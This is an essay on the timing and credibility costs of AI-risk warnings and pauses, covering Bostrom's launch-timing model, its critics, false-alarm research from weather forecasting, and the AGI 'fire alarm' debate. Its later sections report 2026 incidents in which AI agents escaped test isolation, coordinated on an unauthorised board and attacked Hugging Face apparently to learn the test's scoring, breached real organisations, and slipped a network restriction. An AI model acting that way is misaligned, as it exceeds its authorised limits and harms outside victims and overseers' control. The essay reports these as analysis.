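Gan reports lost services separately from risk, and his model leaves out the people who will die of disease and old age while a company pauses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats those deaths as the main harm of waiting. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

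His calculation counts only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of immediately killing everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching whenever *(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

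Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Write *R* for the risk of launching today and *s* for the continuous rate at which research lowers it. Let *m₀* be the annual death rate now (1/40) and *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best delay, in years, is

*t = (1/s) × ln[R(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

or no delay at all if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. If the risk today is 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is still about 19%. If research cuts it by 50% a year, the wait is about four years and the remaining risk is about 3%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because too many of them would die while waiting for a small improvement.

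The advice changes when the rate of safety progress varies over time. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, researchers run safety tests during the pause, and the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. These tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

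The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and most of what living people want apart from long and pleasant lives. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also points out that some settings favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk, and that Bostrom never discusses consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

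Bostrom says in the paper that he has left the interests of future generations for later work, and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He has told critics that he studies the paper's standpoint as one part of a more complicated ethical view, and would not endorse it all things considered. He argues that concern for children and grandchildren favours a longer wait and concern for ageing parents a shorter one, so the two may roughly cancel out. Häggström had anticipated the defence that these are only calculations, and replies that Bostrom is responsible for deciding to publish this analysis first, when policymakers might act on it.

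The objection about future generations is strong enough that the 97% figure should not guide policy. Bostrom cites his own earlier finding that, once future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. Other critics complained that he gives too little weight to the chance that medicine will lengthen lives without superintelligence. He does test a sharp fall in the death rate before launch, and finds that it lengthens the best pauses, but not dramatically unless people also discount the future very little.

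His argument about when safety research is most productive does not depend on counting only living people. If he is right, a pause today would use up political support that could achieve more later, and pushing for one now might be acting too early. But a pause that lasts only a few months has to begin promptly, and a government cannot order one unless it already has the legal powers and inspectors to enforce it. Scientists who accept the argument for a late pause therefore have a reason to push now for those powers and inspectors.

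Bostrom also lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and two of them describe the credibility cost. A pause may come too early and seem pointless, which makes people less willing to pause again. Or people may ignore a call for a pause, see no catastrophe follow, and stop believing those who gave the warning. But he also says that even a failed campaign may increase funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative, which could make *k* negative. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. One critic replied that a pause in 2023 might have been too early, but that one in 2026 probably would not be.

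### The asymmetry-of-costs argument

People often defend early action without a formal model, arguing that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, sets out both sides of this argument. Language models did most of the drafting, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

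If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, then on this view a government that began preparing in the 2020s has at worst paid early for technical staff and for ways of testing and monitoring AI, which it can use anyway.

The case against preparation is that it can do harm far beyond the money spent on it. Rules written too soon may favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers, or block defensive uses of AI. Sarma and colleagues add that these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument for preparation also sets no clear limit on precaution, since a small chance of an enormous loss can justify almost any amount of it.

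The threshold model shows another weakness in the asymmetry argument, which weighs an enormous loss against a small one. That comparison works when the small loss is a campaign's budget. It fails when scientists lose credibility, because a push that fails now can make them less able to prevent a later catastrophe that may be just as bad. The size of the catastrophe is then the same on both sides and cancels out, which is why it does not appear in the formula. Since severity can't settle whether to push early, scientists have to estimate how likely the push is to work and how much a failure would weaken the next one.

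Sarma and colleagues take neither side of the argument. Like Ord, they favour work that is useful whenever AI arrives, and they count forums where countries can coordinate as part of that work. If a government's policies assume the danger is near, they want it to say so and to reconsider as evidence comes in. In the threshold model, a push for lasting measures, such as expert staff and good tests, is justified at a much lower value of *p* than a push for a strict limit on development. Lasting measures should be easier to secure, and they would still be in place if the danger came late.

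## False alarms and what they cost those who warn

The thresholds in the last section depended heavily on *k*, the credibility that scientists lose by pushing early. The values of *k* were invented, and nobody has measured it for warnings about AI. But psychologists have studied why people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters, and weather services have issued enough false alarms for researchers to see how people respond to the next warning.

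A warning that seems to have been wrong can harm the scientist who gave it as well as reduce the audience's trust. The scientist may be ridiculed or lose influence, even if people go on listening to the field as a whole, and colleagues who see this may decide to say nothing. The credibility cost in the threshold model includes only the loss of trust, but colleagues' silence can do as much damage because it weakens scientists' future pushes.

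### The argument that AI warnings succeeded too soon

In June 2023, soon after many leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a statement about extinction, a writer who shared their concern suggested that the campaign might have been "too successful too soon". The argument has five premises:

1. AI that could cause extinction is probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty.
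2. The public has heard something more urgent, because news coverage conveys uncertainty badly. Hinton, for example, was saying 5 to 20 years.
3. By 2028, people will have seen the benefits of AI and some harm from it, but nothing close to a catastrophe.
4. They will decide that the warnings of 2023 were silly, and politicians who staked their reputations on them will be embarrassed.
5. The danger will by then be entering its most acute period, when scientists most need support and will find it harder to get.

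The writer did not think the campaign had been a mistake, because the danger might still come early, and even if it was decades away, governments and researchers would need the time. The writer advised preparing for a backlash. Scientists should say openly that they don't know when the danger will come and that it may well be more than a decade away. They should also work with researchers who study AI's existing harms, who might seem in 2028 to have been right all along.

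One reader replied that if transformative AI was twenty or thirty years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 and people would expect more to come. Few of them would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. The writer accepted this as a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought that personal assistants and automated jobs would keep people talking about the subject even if research stalled.

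A third reader was not convinced, because impressive technology can also make people feel safe. People who benefit from AI every day and see nothing terrible happen may conclude that the alarmists tried to slow down something wonderful. If AI does cause visible harm, people may oppose it over jobs and misinformation, which need not lead to safer systems.

At the end of 2026, it is still unclear whether the danger was more than ten years away in 2023. Kokotajlo's median forecast of 2030 would put it within ten years, while Ord's of 2038 would not. The public heard an urgent message, and some of the urgency may have worn off. In December 2024, Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, told a panel that people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world, though he offered no measurements.

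The prediction that progress would be fairly harmless until 2028 looks weaker. There has been no catastrophe, but the hacks by AI agents and the companies' precautions against biological weapons are closer to what the warnings described than most people would have expected in 2023.

The scientists seem to have kept their audience so far, judging by the prominent names on the September 2026 paper and Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari's call for a ban on superintelligence. These examples don't show how many people stopped listening in the meantime, but they suggest that the reader who expected AI to keep impressing people has had the stronger case so far.

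Nobody can check before 2028 whether support will collapse just as the danger peaks, but that argument may fit the newer warnings better than the old ones. The September paper gives September 2028 as a rough date for automated research. If that date passes without it, critics will have a specific forecast to quote, even though the signatories hedged it.

### Why people hesitate to warn

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants on the fear of blame. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. If the virus emerged, it would kill millions without the vaccine, but if it never emerged, the money would be wasted.

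The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would be anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame made people less willing to warn, but the public group's average willingness was still above the middle of the scale.

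People who warn of an improbable disaster can expect to look foolish, because it probably won't happen. To test whether this matters, Caviola and colleagues asked 539 Americans to imagine warning of a storm. Some were told the storm was 1% likely and would kill 100 million people. The rest were told it was 99% likely and would kill one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. Those warning of the unlikely storm worried more about blame (4.39 against 3.65) and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously (3.67 against 3.24). For both storms, 381 Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity.

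Two of the studies recruited people whose work might involve giving such warnings. The researchers asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine alerting the public to a possible loss of municipal revenue. The policymakers preferred anonymity more when the loss was large and unlikely than when it was small and likely, but the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

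The other study surveyed 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers imagined warning the government and the public about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but less severe. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the unlikely risk and 2.96 for the likely one.

If this worry keeps researchers quiet, it probably also distorts what the public hears. A scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may have good reason to want precautions, but has more to fear from speaking than a colleague who puts it at 80%. The scientists who speak will therefore tend to be the more pessimistic ones. The public will think the profession expects a disaster and, if none comes, that the profession was badly wrong.

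Caviola and colleagues also found that people were much more willing to warn of an unlikely, large-scale risk if someone else already had. In their simulation, differences of opinion were enough to start a cascade in which the most worried people spoke first and made it easier for the rest. A joint statement solves much of the problem of going first by publishing all the names at once. Its organisers still need a first signatory, but they can approach people privately, and nobody has to warn the public alone.

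The fear of blame is also realistic. Participants judged someone else's decision to warn of a risk as less justifiable if the harm did not occur, although the outcome doesn't show whether the decision was sensible at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Caviola and colleagues found it even among judges and lawyers.

People were more willing to warn others when they had objective evidence of the risk. If a warner had said how likely the danger was, people blamed them less when it failed to appear and considered them more trustworthy.

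Most of these results show what people say they would do in imagined situations, where nobody lost a job or faced a hostile journalist. The actual effect could be larger or smaller. The anonymous warning systems the researchers recommend would suit some AI warnings better than others. Employees of AI companies could use them to report what they have seen. But a joint statement persuades people largely through its signatories' names, so anonymity would make it much less persuasive.

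### How much a failed warning should count

The more confident a failed warning was, the more trust a sensible listener would lose in the expert who gave it. Suppose a listener is equally inclined to believe two experts, one who puts the chance of a disaster in the next ten years at 5% and another who puts it at 0.1%. Both expect the decade to pass without a disaster, and if it does, Bayes' rule lowers the listener's confidence in the more worried expert only from 50% to about 49%. If that expert had said 90%, confidence would fall to about 9%.

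One failed warning of a 5% risk is therefore very weak evidence about the person who gave it, although repeated failures add up. If the same expert gave ten such warnings about unrelated dangers and none of the dangers occurred, confidence in the expert would fall to about 38%. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes the same point informally, advising listeners to ask how likely the danger was and whether that justified precautions.

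Warnings about very bad outcomes should in fact fail most of the time. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, people should accept up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack. In general, an alarm is worthwhile if

*p × harm > cost of responding*

where *p* is the chance of an attack. The essay objects to the common assumption that scientists get only one chance to raise the alarm and must save it for an undeniable danger. It recommends keeping quantitative records of people's predictions instead of denouncing every unmet warning.

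One reader pointed out that the shepherd may lose a hundred times as much from an attack as from an alarm, while his neighbours, who have to run up the hill, may lose only ten times as much. In that case, he should call for help when the chance of an attack is above 1%, but they should come only when it is above 10%. If he keeps calling when the chance is 5%, they will stop coming, and he will have no help when the wolf arrives.

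This is a serious objection for scientists who want a moratorium. AI companies and their customers would bear most of the burden, and many of them do not expect a catastrophe. They can reasonably demand a higher probability of catastrophe than the scientists do before accepting a moratorium, and may resent one that later seems unnecessary. Incident reporting is a much smaller burden, so people can agree to it at a lower probability and have less to resent if the danger never appears. How much credibility scientists lose therefore depends on what they ask for as well as on whether they turn out to be right.

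### False alarms about the weather

Weather forecasters face a similar problem. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested it by analysing the decisions of 354 psychology students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of sixty nights, the students could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. At those costs, salting makes sense whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%.

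Most of the students received advice from a computer. For some, it advised salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, which produced many false alarms. For others, the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full results. A compliance score of 1.00 means that the students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who never saw it.

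| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Share of warnings that were false alarms | Freezing nights without a warning, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The students trusted the most alarmist advice least, as the fable of the boy who cried wolf would suggest. But the advice that was most cautious about warning missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and the students' decisions matched it no more often than if they had never received it. LeClerc suggests that these misses offset the benefit of fewer false alarms. This gives scientists a reason not to assume that people will be more willing to act if warnings wait until the danger is more certain.

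The effect was moderate. In Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the researchers describe false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. Telling the students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing the number of false alarms. Among those whose computer used the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved decisions. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without giving the probability did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

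But stating a probability can also discourage people from taking precautions. In earlier experiments in the dissertation, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23% and salting was the right choice, students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature forecast. People can take a small probability as a reason to do nothing. This is a problem for the many scientists who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but serious enough to justify precautions. Giving a figure may protect their reputations but make their audience less likely to act, unless they also explain why a risk of that size deserves a response.

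In another of LeClerc's experiments, students who first saw a series of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. The threshold model in the last section assumed that lost credibility never returns, and this result gives that assumption some support, at least over an hour or so in a laboratory.

Field studies of tornadoes disagree. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, holding other factors constant. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, they found 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. False alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more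 false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Casualties are only indirect evidence of whether people ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their area and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or any other protective action. Yet they did not seem to know that their warnings were less reliable. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. The researchers urged caution about the result, partly because they knew of no earlier direct evidence of the effect.

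In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find a cry wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to have acted. On average, 87% or 88% of the warnings in these people's counties were false, so the results may not apply where false alarms are rare.

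Part of the explanation may be that people distinguish between an honest mistake and an unjustified warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define a false alarm, the most common answer described a justified warning of something that didn't happen. But 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and a few of those respondents accused forecasters of lying. A scientist who shows the evidence behind a warning may therefore lose less trust than one who asks to be taken at their word.

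### How far this carries over to AI

Tornado warnings are frequent, and people learn within an hour whether one came true. Over the years they can work out, at least roughly, how often to believe the forecaster. Nobody can do this with warnings of an AI catastrophe, which has never happened and could happen only once if it is severe enough. We can learn something from the weather studies about how trust responds to repeated mistakes, but we cannot get a value for *k* from them.

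People can also lose more by heeding a false alarm about AI than one about a tornado. Most people who shelter from a tornado lose a few minutes, so they can easily forgive a false alarm, but a company that has delayed a product for a year will remember it. The National Weather Service also doesn't announce that a warning has failed, which may help explain why people underestimate the number of false alarms. Opponents of AI regulation, however, have a strong incentive to publicise a failed AI warning. Both differences suggest that a failed AI warning could do more harm to those who gave it than a failed tornado warning would.

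An audience can also lose interest without a false alarm. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, warnings work less well on people who have already experienced the risk without harm, and early warnings can lose their effect as safe experiences accumulate. Most people now know AI as a useful assistant, and each harmless conversation may make a warning less convincing, whether or not they have been warned before. Scientists who delay a warning to protect their credibility can therefore find people harder to convince when they do speak.

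The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined cases closer to AI policy. It reviewed 88 cases in which critics alleged that governments had regulated a danger that was not real, and found that only four were false alarms. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. One of the four was the US swine flu programme of 1976, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

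We can't use this review to estimate how often warnings are wrong, because its authors started from cases that critics had already picked out. They also favour precaution and did not measure whether the public trusted later warnings less. But the review does show that people often call something a false alarm before anyone can know whether it was one. Successful warnings are especially easy to misjudge. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits, and when 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

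Some movements have also kept their audience for decades even though the disaster they feared has not happened. Campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the 1960s, and governments and newspapers still take the danger seriously. These campaigners had an advantage over AI researchers, because everyone had seen what a nuclear weapon could do. The evidence suggests that a single failed warning usually does limited damage if it was honest about the odds and asked for a proportionate response. The evidence gives little reassurance about a confident prediction that leads to an expensive restriction.

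### The charge that AI researchers have already cried wolf

Some critics say that people fear every new technology. At a conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once seen everything from trains to electricity as the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that rail travel could cause insanity, and New Yorkers in the 1880s had good reason to fear electric wires that killed people in the street, but these were fears of local harm. When some of the public feared in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, physicists explained why it would not. With AI, many of the leading experts are giving the warning.

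Other critics say that researchers have predicted specific AI disasters that did not happen. One writer who considered the charge weak asked publicly for examples around the end of 2024 and got none that fit. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of them probably sympathetic, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that no such predictions exist. Several replies were about proposals for regulation instead. In 2023, for example, The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict controls for a class of models so broad that it included one Meta had already released for anyone to download.

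Scientists can lose credibility by asking for too much regulation, even if they never make a false forecast. Proposing to regulate a model does not mean predicting that it will cause a disaster, just as adopting a building code does not mean predicting a fire. But an audience may not make this distinction, and scientists who propose a rule that would have covered plainly harmless systems look as though they misjudged the danger.

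Critics most readily cite the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It said it was not sure the decision was right and described it as an experiment. It then released larger versions in stages, and published the full model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and people still joke that OpenAI once thought it too dangerous to release.

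OpenAI released an early GPT model in stages because it was worried about deception and abuse, not extinction, so the case isn't evidence that researchers have cried wolf about extinction. It wasn't clearly a false alarm about deception and abuse either. OpenAI had described a possible harm and looked for signs of it during the staged release, which did little harm to anyone, and people later used better models for the purposes OpenAI had feared. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* reports that its author was asked more than once whether people in AI safety had cried wolf over the model, and could not recall anyone who had.

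GPT-2 is better evidence of how people remember a warning. OpenAI stated its uncertainty and named limited harms, but people remembered a simpler story in which experts had panicked over a toy. The writer of June 2023 expected the warnings about extinction to be treated the same way. The episode also shows a limit of the advice to state a probability, because stating one helps only if the audience hears it. Even so, hundreds of researchers still warned about AI four years later, and governments listened to them.

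Warnings with short deadlines are the most likely to be seen as false alarms, as Hinton's statements show. In 2023, he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can fairly call that forecast wrong before 2043. A range that wide does little harm to his credibility if nothing happens soon, but it also gives legislators little reason to hurry. His recent remark that Congress has "maybe a year" is more urgent, but it puts his credibility at greater risk. He was talking about the time left to act, so a 2027 without a disaster would not prove him wrong, but many people would remember it as the year he had predicted one.

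## Waiting for a clear sign of danger, and agreeing on one in advance

Scientists who fear for their credibility could wait for a sign of danger that nobody can dispute. In the decision model, waiting had option value only if a usable sign was likely to come before the danger. People who worry about AI disagree about whether to expect one.

### The argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will make it socially safe to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for safety work to be useful yet and proposed to start when it was nearer.

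He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then released white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Some students were alone, while others sat with two other participants or with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires.

Among students on their own, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% of those sitting with the actors did, according to Macmillan's social psychology textbook. When all three people were genuine participants, somebody reported it in three of the eight groups. If each of those students had acted independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups. According to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students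 on their own noticed the smoke within about five seconds, while in the groups it took more than twenty seconds for anyone to notice.

Psychologists call the main cause pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure, sees the others looking calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thought embarrassment mattered more, and that fire alarms get people out of buildings mainly by removing it. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he couldn't remember one that had signaled a real fire. But everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

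Yudkowsky argued that people will always be able to explain away signs of danger from AI. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, looked to Yudkowsky like a more general advance, but anyone could plausibly say that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

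People close to an invention can also fail to foresee it. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky chose these examples to support his argument, so they don't show how often experts make this mistake. He accepted that other people had said "fifty years" and been right, but argued that not yet knowing how to do something feels the same to an inventor whether the answer is two years away or fifty.

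One reader of the essay put its argument mathematically. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Likewise, if AGI depends on a breakthrough that has the same small chance of happening each year, the expected wait stays the same until the breakthrough happens. AI research differs somewhat because researchers can watch benchmark scores rise, but they don't know which score on which test would mean that the danger was close.

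Yudkowsky also doubted that confident experts had worked-out forecasts. At one conference, most of the famous researchers on a panel agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively gave examples. One was confident that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on a language-understanding test where it had recently scored between 50 and 60%. A few months later, researchers unexpectedly reached about 70%.

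His other evidence was a survey of 352 researchers. One random group, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task instead, gave 44 years. Commenters pointed out that the first group had already answered questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed their answer later. Even so, a forecast that shifts by 77 years depending on how the question is asked can't serve as an alarm.

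### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed that fear of looking scared makes people too relaxed about risks. But she did not think people were waiting for an alarm or needed one.

She pointed out that fire alarms often fail to do what Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. When people do leave, it may be because someone in authority tells them to, because they can't stand the noise, or because they were asleep and didn't know about the fire until the alarm rang.

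In her experience, groups usually respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. She thought the same was true of larger risks. In 1976, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. But the Academy looked into it only because a smaller group was already worried.

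Research on bystanders gives her some support. The CNM textbook cites a 2011 analysis of more than 105 studies by Fischer and colleagues, which found that the presence of other people discouraged helping less when the emergency was clear. The Macmillan textbook adds that pluralistic ignorance does not paralyse bystanders who can talk to one another and are encouraged to do so. Scientists can also talk to one another, and they have years rather than minutes to do so.

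Grace also observed that somebody has to build a fire alarm and teach people what it means. She thought an announcement that Stephen Hawking considered AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for judging the danger. When hundreds of scientists sign a joint statement, they take the same responsibility. On her account, scientists who wait for an alarm before making a statement could partly supply that alarm themselves.

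One reader replied that Yudkowsky would probably agree natural alarms are rare. The reader thought the problem was that making a danger common knowledge takes deliberate work and a lot of resources, and nobody does that work for most risks.

Events since 2017 support Grace's view that fear of embarrassment need not keep people silent until there is an alarm. Hundreds of prominent people signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, although no single event had settled the question. Events also support Yudkowsky's view that people would keep disagreeing about what counts as an alarm, since sceptics have not agreed on any sign that would change their minds. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI systems have now passed all these milestones, and most people did not conclude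 that AGI was near. Scientists therefore don't need to wait for an alarm before voicing concern, and those who wait for one that will convince the sceptics may wait too long.

### What a warning shot has to do

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes such milestones from warning shots. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, such as a system trying to break out of a laboratory, that falls short of catastrophe but could change minds or policy. People can learn from one without agreeing on how close AGI is.

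A clear sign of danger helps only if somebody outside the company where it appears finds out about it, enough people see it as evidence of the larger risk and not just as one company's mistake, and there is still time to adopt measures and make them work.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by an international group with many Chinese members, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared as of 31 August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the others, the public may depend on the company or the victim to disclose an incident.

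Even when everyone notices an event, they may draw the wrong lesson from it. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Americans already knew about Soviet advances in bombs and missiles, but only the satellite alarmed them. Congress put large sums into education within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. The alarm led the United States to race harder. A frightening AI incident could have the same effect if a government decides that its rivals are ahead. Fears about AI also range from lost jobs to extinction, and people watching for different dangers may not all treat the same incident as a warning.

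### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

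Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Nobody had told the models to attack real targets, and no physical injuries have been reported.

People found out about both incidents, but not quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest about three months after it happened. If the victims had been smaller or less able to spot an intrusion, the public might have found out even later.

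The incidents are harder to interpret. METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. A sceptic can reasonably say that OpenAI built a leaky test and got a security failure. A worried scientist can answer that hundreds of agents cooperated to get past their restrictions to pursue a goal nobody had given them, and that more capable agents might do so with more at stake. The evidence fits both readings, as Yudkowsky predicted would be true of any early warning sign. But the incidents weaken the claim that such behaviour happens only in artificial demonstrations, which sceptics could make with more confidence a year earlier.

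### What companies and governments did next

The companies acted within weeks. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

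These pauses did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that this incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By November, OpenAI had released another flagship model.

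Governments mostly investigated and talked. In September, US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and the United States announced a channel with China to discuss AI incidents. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of several AI companies, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, so the incident cannot have caused it. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that month was voluntary, and none of these steps required a company to stop anything.

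As warning shots, the incidents changed companies' behaviour more than governments'. Companies could act fast because they needed nobody's permission, but they also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. If scientists had already persuaded a government to create inspection powers, officials could have checked that decision.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Hinton thinks it will take something worse. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports an interview with him that The Guardian published on 3 November 2026. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* recounts that in the interview he compared the summer's incidents with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He expected the equivalent of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster later in 2026 or in 2027, such as an AI-driven attack that causes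 a huge power cut or shuts down the financial system for a week.

Hinton said that people could recover from such an event and that it might finally make leaders take notice. According to the Hungarian news site 444, he meant the world's leaders except Trump. Lebanon24's *أحد آباء الذكاء الاصطناعي يتوقع كارثة كبرى* adds that heads of AI companies also fear an AI Chernobyl, because it could permanently ruin AI's reputation, as the original did to nuclear power's. That gives them a commercial reason to prevent one, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

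The history of nuclear power suggests that an accident can prompt one country's industry to act on safety but may do little for safety in other countries. After the Three Mile Island accident, American power companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. Seven years later, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, where the reactor design was different and the American inspectors had no authority.

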